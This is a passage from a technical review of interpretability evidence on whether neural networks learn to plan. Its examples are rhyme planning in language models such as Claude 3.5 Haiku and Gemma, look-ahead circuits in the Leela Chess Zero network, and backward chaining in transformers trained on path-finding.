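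Alternatively, the features most useful for predicting the current word may also help with later ones. Wu and colleagues call these features breadcrumbs. For example, a network that has read "the dogs" needs to represent a plural subject to predict "are", and the same feature helps it choose "their" several words later. A probe could then find information about later words even though training never favoured preparing for them.

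To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" networks without the $j>i$ terms. A myopic network can still use earlier activations, but training never adjusts those activations to improve the prediction of later words.

The first test was an artificial task in which it helps to prepare early. At each position, a two-layer transformer received a random number $x_n$ and a switch. It had to output $x_n$ when the switch was off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers when it was on. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ as soon as $x_n$ arrives doesn't help with the current output, but it saves work later. With the switch on 30% of the time, the normalised error was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training. Always answering zero would have scored 1.26. Ordinary training still did far better than myopic training when the switch was on only 1% of the time, even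 though about 90% of the prepared values were never used.

The difference was much smaller on English text. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 networks from scratch on prediction alone. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network that couldn't use earlier positions scored 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context. For a model of this size, breadcrumbs explain most of what earlier positions contribute.

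Wu and colleagues tested Pythia base models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with model size. They started these runs from checkpoints that had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so the myopic versions may have kept some pre-cached features. This makes the comparison less clean than the one with GPT-2.

Later work on a larger model also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes linear models that predict tokens up to five places ahead from the activations of Gemma 2, a Google model. These linear models relied less on pre-cached features than on features that directly served the next token. Google publishes Gemma 2 in base and instruction-tuned forms, and only a result from the base form would show the effect of prediction training alone.

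The training data also affect how much information a model's computation carries about later steps. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares models trained by prediction on strings from a formal grammar with models trained the same way on path-finding problems. In the grammar models, the computation before each output carried information mainly about the next few tokens. In the path-finding models, it also carried a relatively large amount about later steps, whether the models were trained to predict one token at a time or several. These results are correlational, so they don't show that the models used the information to choose their first step.

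The network in the sine task prepares an intermediate result but doesn't choose between possible futures, so its pre-caching is not yet planning. Breadcrumbs could still help to build a planner, since later training could make use of an accidental feature. The distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs therefore matters most for the stronger idea that learning to predict itself leads a network to work out where a sentence is going.

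### A rabbit at the end of the line

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of that idea because the first line constrains a word that comes many tokens later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, so this experiment doesn't test a base model.

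The researchers built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features contributed to the word "rabbit". They found important features at the line break, before the second line began, although they had expected Haiku to improvise. The sound of "grab it" activated rhyme features, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

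To check that these features mattered, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" in Haiku and added a "green" feature taken from another poem, testing one token position at a time. Only the intervention at the line break changed the last word. Suppressing "rabbit" alone also changed the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features had been promoting features for comparisons, which lead to phrases such as "like a". With the "rabbit" features suppressed, Haiku wrote a transition suited to "habit".

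Lindsey and colleagues then inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. When they inserted "green" after a first line about moonlight, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The inserted word therefore affected both the ending and the words that led to it.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their substitute network may have missed such features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always choose a word in advance. More generally, they estimate that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

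### Information at the line break, and its use

In their couplet experiments on open models, Ma and Rui distinguish two findings. A position in the network holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode the coming rhyme there much better than at other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" if replacing its activations with those from a prompt with another rhyme substantially redirects the output to that rhyme. Ma and Rui don't say whether their models were base or instruction-tuned.

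On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In rhyming couplets, the rhyme also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the break predicted it far better. These probes did better than probes at the first word of the second line, and this advantage grew with model size in all three model families. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, only the largest models had an advantage clearly above zero.

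Only one of the 14 models, Gemma-3-27B, passed the stricter test at the line break. The table gives Ma and Rui's results for every model, including results for patches at the rhyme word. Each figure is the share of second lines that took on the new rhyme when all layers were patched at once. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Family | Sizes | Rhyme word replaced | Line break replaced |
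|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 1%, 15%, 42%, 53%, 63%, 76% | 7%, 2%, 7%, 2%, 7%, 1% |
| Gemma-3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 37%, 78%, 90%, 85% | 1%, 0%, 0%, 67% |
| Llama-3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 59%, 87%, 79%, 75% | 2%, 0%, 0%, 2% |

The high numbers for the rhyme word are weak evidence of planning, because replacing everything the network computes at that word is much like giving it a different first line. A model that doesn't plan, and looks back at the rhyme word only when it has to produce a rhyme, would respond in the same way.

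In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced information about the rhyme as it moved from the rhyme word to the line break. When they replaced one layer at a time, changes at the rhyme word worked in the early layers but lost their effect around layer 30 of 62. Changes at the line break became effective at about the same depth, peaking at 63% at layer 33. When the researchers isolated the path through the five attention heads that together carry the rhyme, it reproduced about 90% of this peak effect. These estimates are based on five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and the rate for individual pairs at the peak layer ranged from 40% to 90%.

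The other 13 models may still plan. A model could choose its target at the rhyme word, where a patch can't distinguish a chosen target from the sound of the word. The result in Gemma-3-27B is also weaker evidence of planning than the result in Haiku. The patch shows that the model uses a rhyme sound represented at the line break, but Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme at the end, so they didn't test whether the model wrote the rest of the line to suit it.

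Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in ordinary stories between the information a model holds and the information it uses. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, probes could predict the animal fairly well before the sentence began. But when they swapped in the final-token activations from a prompt that led to a different animal, that animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The sentences also showed little sign of preparation, since descriptions such as "small, curious" fit almost any animal.

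### What base models do

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, provide the most direct evidence about what models learn from prediction alone. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions except for Qwen3 32B, which had no open base version. They averaged a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token of a new couplet.

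Adding this difference at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, where it worked in both the base and tuned versions. A model can therefore learn to carry a usable rhyme forward to the line break without reward.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the second line leads up to its rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what remained. If the model had built the line around a rhyme such as "light", the remaining words should make that rhyme more likely. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. For steered lines, they produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme for unsteered lines.

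This suggests that even small base models prepare for a rhyme, but an average over lines that end in "light", "night" and "bright" may carry some of the meaning of those words as well as their sound. It could steer the second line toward the subject of light, which would make "light" a likely ending even if the model never planned it.

A second experiment tested for planning only one word ahead, without rhyme. Maar and colleagues asked questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart", and steered the models at the question mark from one noun to the other. In all 23 models, the choice between "a" and "an" shifted to suit the new noun before the model had written it. Some information about the coming noun therefore affects the choice of article in base models too.

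Longer preparation is harder to establish. In the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually make a significant difference only near the end of the second. This looks more like the model retrieving a rhyme late in the line than using it to shape the whole line.

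Hanna and Ameisen reached a similar conclusion about instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line ending direct attention back to the first line and retrieve its rhyme. When the researchers weakened the original rhyme features and strengthened those for another rhyme, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. But with the steering still on, the models produced the new rhyme about as often after the original words as after the changed ones, so the changed words didn't noticeably help the models reach it.

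This seems to conflict with the result from Maar and colleagues, whose models included Qwen3. The results may differ because Hanna and Ameisen kept steering toward the rhyme when they compared the two sets of words, which could have hidden a small contribution from the words themselves. Maar and colleagues removed every other cue to the rhyme, so their test is more sensitive to weak preparation.

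### Size and the pressure to plan

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning for a single upcoming word. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural ending is "an accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Features for the coming noun were active before the article. Removing them made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them fivefold helped the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models in cases they had failed.

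The smaller models could fail to plan ahead even when they had the relevant knowledge. In a similar task with "is" and "are", they could write "there are 1 dog", getting the subtraction right but choosing the verb without taking the answer into account. So a network can learn a useful computation without learning to use its result when choosing earlier words.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, and that models learn it only after easier ways of reducing the loss have run out. Planning for an article and planning for a rhyme use different circuits, so a model has to learn each separately. It would therefore have several narrow planning habits before it had a general planner. In the couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found a few features for particular words that seemed to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night". When they inserted these features into children's stories,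 the models produced the target word in a coherent, suitably adapted sentence in at most about 10% of cases. The 14-billion-parameter model did best.

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan have made a related argument about teacher forcing, which means always giving the network the real preceding text during pretraining. Suppose the text says "an accountant" and the network wrongly gives a higher probability to "a". The training loss penalises that one prediction, but the network is then given the correct "an" and continues from there. It never has to finish a sentence after its own wrong choice. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs would make it continue from its mistakes, which might create more pressure to plan.

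Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than base models on Maar and colleagues' planning measures, so further training may strengthen planning that began in pretraining. But the tuned models also rhymed better, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reward from the effects of the rest of that training.

Larger models do better in most of these experiments, but size alone doesn't determine which models plan. Steering at the line break affects Gemma2 9B but not Llama-3.1-70B. Tokenisation may matter, because Gemma treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, whereas Qwen and Llama combine them. It can't be the whole explanation, though, since the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them and still failed Ma and Rui's test.

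The number of layers a model uses is a less direct measure of planning. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, skipped individual layers while models worked through research, coding and table tasks over several turns. In later turns, their predictions depended on more of the middle and deep layers. The models included Qwen3-30B-Thinking, GLM-4.5-Air and a MiniMax model, none of which was a base model. The input also grew with every turn, so the extra computation may have gone into keeping track of earlier turns as much as into planning future steps.

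### Is a rhyme chosen in advance a plan?

Planning has three conditions: forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them and acting on the result. Haiku meets the third most clearly, because changing the target word changed the rest of the line.

Haiku's rhyming only partly meets the first condition, because "rabbit" is just the last word of the line, and a plan would also include some of the words leading up to it. The comparison features are evidence of one such intermediate step, but Lindsey and colleagues found them when they traced the word "like", and their experiments don't show that Haiku had already chosen the phrase at the line break. Haiku could have produced the same line by choosing only the last word in advance and then writing toward it out of habit.

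The evidence for evaluation is weaker still. Haiku had two candidates active at once, which a comparison would require. But both words match the sound of "grab it", and Haiku could select the more strongly activated one without predicting the line it would produce. In the "green" experiment, Haiku often wrote a line leading to a word that broke the rhyme, which also counts against evaluation. That evidence is limited, because a strong enough intervention might override a check that normally works.

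A better test would give a model two rhymes that fit the first line equally well, in a context where one leads to a sensible second line and the other to nonsense. If the model evaluates its options, its representation of the bad rhyme should weaken before the second line begins, and should recover when the researcher blocks the features that represent the nonsensical line. In a base model, this result would show that training on prediction alone had taught the model to compare possible continuations, which no couplet experiment has yet shown.

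## Look-ahead in a chess network trained to imitate search

It's hard to test whether a language model compares possible continuations of a couplet, because a line of verse seldom has one right ending. The test is easier in chess, because a strong engine can establish which sequence of moves wins, and researchers can then look for that sequence inside a network that chooses a move without searching. Most of this work uses the network of Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a very strong open-source chess engine. The network learned to reproduce a planner's choices, so studying it also tests whether imitation supplies planning subroutines.

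### Copying the conclusions of a search

Leela normally plays with a network and a search procedure working together. The network has a policy head, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the method that MuZero uses, and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out how it works. It repeatedly follows a path down the tree of possible moves. At each position $s$ it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

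$$q_a+\frac{c\,p_a\sqrt{n}}{n_a+1}.$$

Here $p_a$ is the probability the policy head gives the move, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has already tried it, $n$ is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and $q_a$ is the average value of the positions the move has led to. The factor $c$ grows slowly with the number of tries. At first the search mostly tries moves to which the policy head gives high probability, but it keeps trying a move only if the move leads to good positions. When a path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search passes the result back up the path.

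The engine's training games are games against itself. For each position in them, the policy head learns to match the final visit counts by minimising the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

If the search made 800 visits and 600 of them went to a knight move, the target probability for that move is 0.75. This is behaviour cloning with a probability for each move as the target instead of a single move. Unlike a model trained on written records of search, the network is trained only on the search's final result, without the lines the search explored after the knight move or the reply that nearly refuted it.

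Self-play training involves more than imitation. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network a better target. Game results also affect training, because the value head learns to predict them and its estimates guide the search.

Leela, the network that researchers have studied most closely, was trained slightly outside this loop. According to Jenner and colleagues, its developers used supervised learning on searches by an earlier model. Leela therefore learned from a fixed record, but self-play had already improved the earlier model. Leela's two heads, which predict the search's choice and who will win, share the same 15 layers. A look-ahead circuit in those layers could have formed because it helped with either prediction, and no study of Leela discussed here separates these explanations.

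In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a network that is a purer case of imitation. It learned from the evaluations of a fixed conventional chess engine, Stockfish, so there was no self-play loop. Jenner and colleagues note that it resembles Leela's network in architecture and strength, and suggest that it may have learned to look ahead too. They didn't test this, and neither did the two later studies that repeated their methods on Leela.

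### A knight sacrifice

In one of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues use, White's only winning move is to put a knight on the square g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The first move loses a knight, and only the rook move justifies it. (A "move" here is one turn by one player, so the rook move is the third move of the line.)

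The researchers wanted positions like this, where recognizing a familiar pattern is unlikely to be enough to find the right move. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and discarded any in which a very small network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

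Leela's network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, with its own activations. A move's score depends only on the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that the network might also store information about a future move at that move's squares, so information about the rook move would be at h4. They tested this by replacing the activations at one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board where the knight move no longer worked.

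In the early layers, the patch mattered most on the square where the two boards differed. In the middle layers it mattered most on h4, and in the late layers on g6, where the knight lands. The same pattern held across the dataset. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Each puzzle has 61 squares besides the altered one and the targets of the first and third moves, and the largest effect from patching any one of them averaged only 0.55.

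Information stored at h4 can affect the choice of g6 only if part of the network moves it there. Jenner and colleagues found that an attention head, L12H12, often does this. In 29.8% of puzzles, its strongest connection ran from the third move's target square to the first move's. Cutting this connection reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

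Other heads seem to work out what a future move would achieve. The researchers identified 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In the example, a rook head could carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook there would attack. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's target square in the heads for the relevant piece. This reduced the log-odds of the network's choice by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the closest the study comes to the evaluation part of planning, because the blocked information concerns the consequences of a move not yet played.

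The last experiment used a probe to read out the future move. Given the first move's target square $t_1$, it scored every square $y$ as a possible target for the third move:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c\right),$$

where $h_y$ is the list of activations on square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The form copies the way an attention head compares two squares. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The figure is so high partly because the dataset contains only puzzles with one best line that Leela solves.

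The selection of puzzles limits the other results too. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. In the other 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, and the single connection in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 together.

The experiments also follow only one line of play, and patching the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. A planner should take the reply into account, because a sacrifice works only if the opponent has no good response. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their dataset may be too obvious to matter, but they aren't sure.

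### Longer lines and a second option

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In the knight puzzle, for example, the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere.

The later the move, the less accurately probes recovered it. Accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still above that for a random network. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in puzzles where the third and fourth moves landed on one square and the fifth on another, as when the player makes a second sacrifice and then follows it up. The effect almost disappeared when the fourth and fifth moves shared a square. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

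L12H12 seems to carry information back from the fifth move as well as from the third. It responds to the same arrangement of squares wherever it occurs in the line, so it appears to be a reusable component. But it matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active in lines that don't. In three-move puzzles where the second move doesn't land on the first move's square, patching any single head had little effect. The network seems to rely on several overlapping mechanisms, each covering certain kinds of position, rather than one general planner.

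Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line. The test used 609 positions in which Leela gave each of two moves a probability of about one half. Suppose one line begins with a bishop move and the other with a rook move, and their follow-up moves are on different squares. Damaging the information on the square of the rook line's follow-up often made the network more likely to choose the bishop move, and vice versa. The network's choice therefore depended on the follow-up moves in both lines.

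This is better evidence of comparison than anything from the couplets, but the comparison could be very simple. The move probabilities add up to one, so anything that lowers the rook move's score raises the bishop move's probability. Two separate circuits, each following one line, would give the same result, and L12H12 does seem to handle the two lines independently. That may still count as a minimal kind of search, in which the network judges each first move partly by what follows it and the final step picks the best score. Cruz says the experiments can't show whether the network plans or does sophisticated pattern matching.

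### Solutions that the output discards

Cruz, like Jenner and colleagues, mainly studied positions that Leela gets right. Sandmann and colleagues looked at positions it gets wrong, using a logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped early. For each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the activations to the policy head, which gave a complete set of move probabilities.

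In a tournament between these partial networks, playing strength rose with depth. The policy read after layer 11 was rated 1117, the one from the penultimate layer 1670, and the full network 2268. The preferred move often changed between layers. Policies from early layers tended to favour captures, for instance, while those from later layers gave weight to checks and sacrifices.

Sandmann and colleagues use the term "forgotten puzzles" for positions where an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output didn't. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier correct moves were on the board, so the network could finish the line if it was given the first move.

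In one example, a queen can capture on f1 with check and force mate on the next move, while every other legal move loses. The capture's probability was 88% after layer 12, but fell to 31% after the penultimate layer and 6% in the final output. The most probable move in the final output was withdrawing the queen to c8, at 37%.

A layer could also favour the right move without calculating that it works. In this example, the capture was already the top choice after the first layer, where the network favours captures in general and has done little calculation. To check for look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and probes could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Cutting the single connection in L12H12 reduced the log-odds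 of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In the queen example, it lowered the probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

Look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test, by a fairly strict criterion based on how much more the third move's square matters than a random square. It is harder to show that the intermediate answer depended on look-ahead. The researchers tested this on 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move was still ranked first at the penultimate layer. Cutting the connection in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. Cutting the corresponding connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%.

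The true share could be higher, since information can travel by other routes. But the evidence that the network calculated the right move and then discarded it is strongest for only some of the 8,648 positions. In the others, a simpler preference for checks or captures may have produced the right move at an intermediate layer.

### A preference for safe play

Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and more than three quarters of the correct first moves are checks. In 68.3% of cases, the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the late layers had learned to prefer safety.

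To measure such preferences, they borrowed the hand-written scoring terms of an old version of Stockfish, which put numbers on things such as the safety of a king or the threats against a player's pieces. If a term has the value $c(s)$ in the current position and $c(s')$ after a move $m$, the preference at layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s')-c(s)\bigr].$$

This is the average change in the term if the player picks moves with that layer's probabilities. Over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

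The researchers then steered the network against this tendency. For each term, they used ordinary game positions, and no puzzles, to calculate the direction in the activations that most increased the full network's preference for it. When they pushed the penultimate layer's activations on all 64 squares away from concern about the opponent's threats, the solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose it. Steering along random directions had much less effect.

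This is good causal evidence that caution contributes to the override. It's weaker evidence that steering only uncovers solutions already there, because with the same setting the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Sacrifices and checks are the right move far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so steering toward aggression will produce some right answers even without look-ahead.

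Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the safety terms were simply labels for captures, checks and similar moves. Terms that separated such moves more clearly tended to steer better, but three of the four safety terms, including the one for the opponent's threats, worked better than this relationship predicted. The researchers don't identify the circuit behind the preference, but its location is fairly clear. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct solution was still present after the last attention step, so only the last feed-forward step could have removed it. Steering as early as layer 2 worked nearly as well as steering late, and about three quarters of its benefit still appeared in the final layer.

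### Was the network copying a bad example?

The network might have been imitating the search correctly. If the search usually rejected these sacrifices, the policy head should reject them too, and the mistake would be in the training target.

Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search on every forgotten puzzle with the same settings that had produced the training data. The correct move received 93.1% of the search's visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network toward the solution. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the network's training loss was lower at the penultimate layer than at the output.

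They then compared the two layers on solved puzzles and inside the complete engine. With a search budget of one position, the engine plays the move the network rates highest, so the final layer by definition scores 0% on forgotten puzzles and 100% on solved ones.

| Measure | Forgotten, penultimate layer | Forgotten, final layer | Solved, penultimate layer | Solved, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
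| Cross-entropy to the search's visit counts (lower is better) | 1.716 | 2.223 | 1.026 | 0.523 |
| Median probability of the correct move | 0.262 | 0.159 | 0.469 | 0.795 |
| Correct move played, budget of 1 position | 43.7% | 0% | 76.7% | 100% |
| Correct move played, budget of 8 | 75.3% | 53.7% | 98.6% | 99.98% |
| Correct move played, budget of 128 | 94.8% | 92.0% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the network rather than its objective. The rule for computing the target was right, but they add that these positions most likely never occurred in training, so the cause may lie as much in the choice of training positions as in the network. A preference for safe moves could reduce the average training loss in ordinary games and then carry over to rare positions where it is wrong. The final layer is still useful overall, since it raises the network's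 rating by about 600 points.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head estimates a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. But these estimates come from playing each move and giving the network the resulting position, so they don't clearly show that it had found the correct move beforehand. Before either move is played, the average estimated chance of winning in forgotten puzzles is 21.6%, compared with 75.6% after the correct move. In the queen example, the estimate rises from 1.4% to 99.8%.

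The low estimate has two possible explanations. The network may represent the winning line without fully encoding that it wins, or the estimate may reflect the chance that the player will miss the move, since the value head learned to predict how games end when engines like Leela play them. Sandmann and colleagues found support for the second. They averaged the value head's estimates after every legal move, weighted by how likely the network was to play each one, and got 23.0%, close to the 21.6% it gave before the move. We therefore can't tell from the estimate whether the look-ahead circuits had evaluated the line as good.

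### Influence without control

The fourth link in the claim is that a learned planner governs behaviour, and the forgotten puzzles show why a causal effect isn't enough to establish this. In the queen example, cutting one connection makes the right move about six times less likely, which is the usual kind of evidence for look-ahead. But the network withdraws its queen with or without the connection. Patching studies that report only changes in log-odds can therefore find a working part of a planner that doesn't decide the move, so researchers also need to check how often the intervention changes the action.

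Leon Lang's simple model of shards, in which several influences add their scores for each action, may help explain what is happening. Look-ahead raises the score of the sacrifice, a preference for safety raises the score of the quiet move, and the network plays the move with the higher total. Lang's formula describes learning from reward, but imitation has the same weakness. If look-ahead and caution favor the same move in most training positions, training does little to make look-ahead the stronger of the two where they disagree.

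The network often follows the calculated line. It solved nearly three puzzles for every forgotten one, even though the filter had removed puzzles that a weak network could solve. So the fourth link holds in many difficult positions and fails in a recognisable class of them, mostly sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues also saw forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran the causal tests on only one network.

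With a budget of 2,048 positions, the complete engine's outer search finds the correct move in 99.1% of the forgotten puzzles, because it tries the sacrifice and the value head then rates the resulting position as winning. A network that has to act on its first answer can't use search to correct its mistakes.

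## Learning from solutions and learning from records of search

Leela's network learned only from the result of each search, but a demonstrator could also show the search itself. Suppose a small graph has two routes from a start point S. One runs through A and B to C, and the other runs through D and E to the goal, F. A training example can contain only the finished path, or it can include the search that found it.

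| Training data | What the network learns to reproduce |
|---|---|
| Finished path | S, D, E, F |
| Search record | From S to A, to B, to C. C isn't the goal and leads nowhere. Back to S. From S to D, to E, to F. F is the goal. Path: S, D, E, F |

In both cases the network also receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the connections. The names of the points change between examples, so the network can't memorise a route.

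### Working back from the goal

A transformer can learn to find paths from examples that show only the finished path, with no record of the search. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer on 150,000 random binary trees with 16 points each. Each example gave the tree's connections, its root and a goal at the tip of a branch, followed by the path from root to goal. The trained network wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

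The researchers then worked out the network's method, which they call backward chaining. In the small graph, it would work as follows. The first layer stores each connection's starting point with its end point, so the entry for F also holds E. The network copies the goal, F, to the position where it will make its prediction. An attention head in the next layer finds the connection that ends at F and copies its starting point, E. The following layers do the same for E and then for D, which leads back to S, so D is the right first step.

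With six layers, the network can climb at most five connections this way. To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output on one tree with its output on another tree that had the same point at the relevant distance above the goal. The network kept nearly all its accuracy on paths of up to five connections, as expected if the head contributes only the identity of that point.

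For longer paths, the network also works backwards from other points in the tree. It stores the resulting path fragments at token positions it no longer needs, then joins them to the chain from the goal. Patching those positions had a large effect when the goal was more than five connections away, but none when it was four or fewer away. The last two layers add a cruder rule that favours next points that aren't dead ends.

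Backward chaining is a clear case of a planning subroutine learned from imitation, because it extends a path and determines the next step. But each node in a tree has only one parent, so the network can trace the path upwards without comparing alternatives.

### Following a path without learning to choose it

The small graph is a path-star graph, in which separate arms of equal length extend from a central point. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained several networks on finished paths through such graphs, using 200,000 examples for each graph shape. The networks fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path only about as often as if they had picked an arm at random. GPT-2 Large, pretrained on text, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, did no better.

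The cause is teacher forcing, because the correct path so far makes the later points easy to predict.

| Correct path so far | Target | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| S | D | Work back from F to E, then from E to D |
| S, D | E | Look up the connection that starts at D |
| S, D, E | F | Look up the connection that starts at E |

Looking up a connection is easy, so the network soon learns to do it, and the last two targets then have nothing more to teach. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. A network that guesses evenly among $d$ arms at the first step and then follows the connections has a loss of

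$$\log d+0+\dots+0=\log d,$$

or about 0.69 with two arms. All of that loss comes from the first step.

To predict the first step correctly on new graphs, the network has to learn the whole backward chain from that one target. Getting only some of the chain right doesn't help, because a single wrong step makes it end at an arbitrary point. If each of $l$ steps requires the right operation from a set $C$, there are $|C|^l$ combinations, which is 100,000 for ten operations and five steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, learning from the first step alone takes time exponential in $l$. Learning from reward has the same problem when a planner's parts are useful only in combination.

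Further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. The exceptions were graphs with many arms, where training was difficult. When the researchers reversed the training paths, so that the network had to write F, E, D, S, even networks trained from scratch learned the task, because every step was now a lookup.

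In the third experiment, the network was trained to predict every point on the correct path from the graph alone, with the path itself hidden. This was usually so hard that the networks couldn't fit even the training data. On some easier graphs, though, they learned to choose the right arm. The later points became accurate first, which suggests that the network found E from F and only then D from E.

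The path-star networks choose at random at the first step, so checking and correcting their later steps wouldn't recover a plan. This differs from the gradual drift of an imitator that makes small errors. A network with a 1% error rate per token has an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens, but it may still have learned a good plan and executed it badly.

### The mix of easy and hard examples

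Brinkmann and colleagues also used finished paths and teacher forcing, so the different result probably comes from the shape of the graphs. In a branching tree, the last point often has two possible next points, and the lookup can't determine which is right. The choices also vary in difficulty. The network needs to trace back only one step when it is two connections from the goal, and two steps when it is a little further away. Each extra step of backward chaining therefore improves some predictions before the network has learned the full chain.

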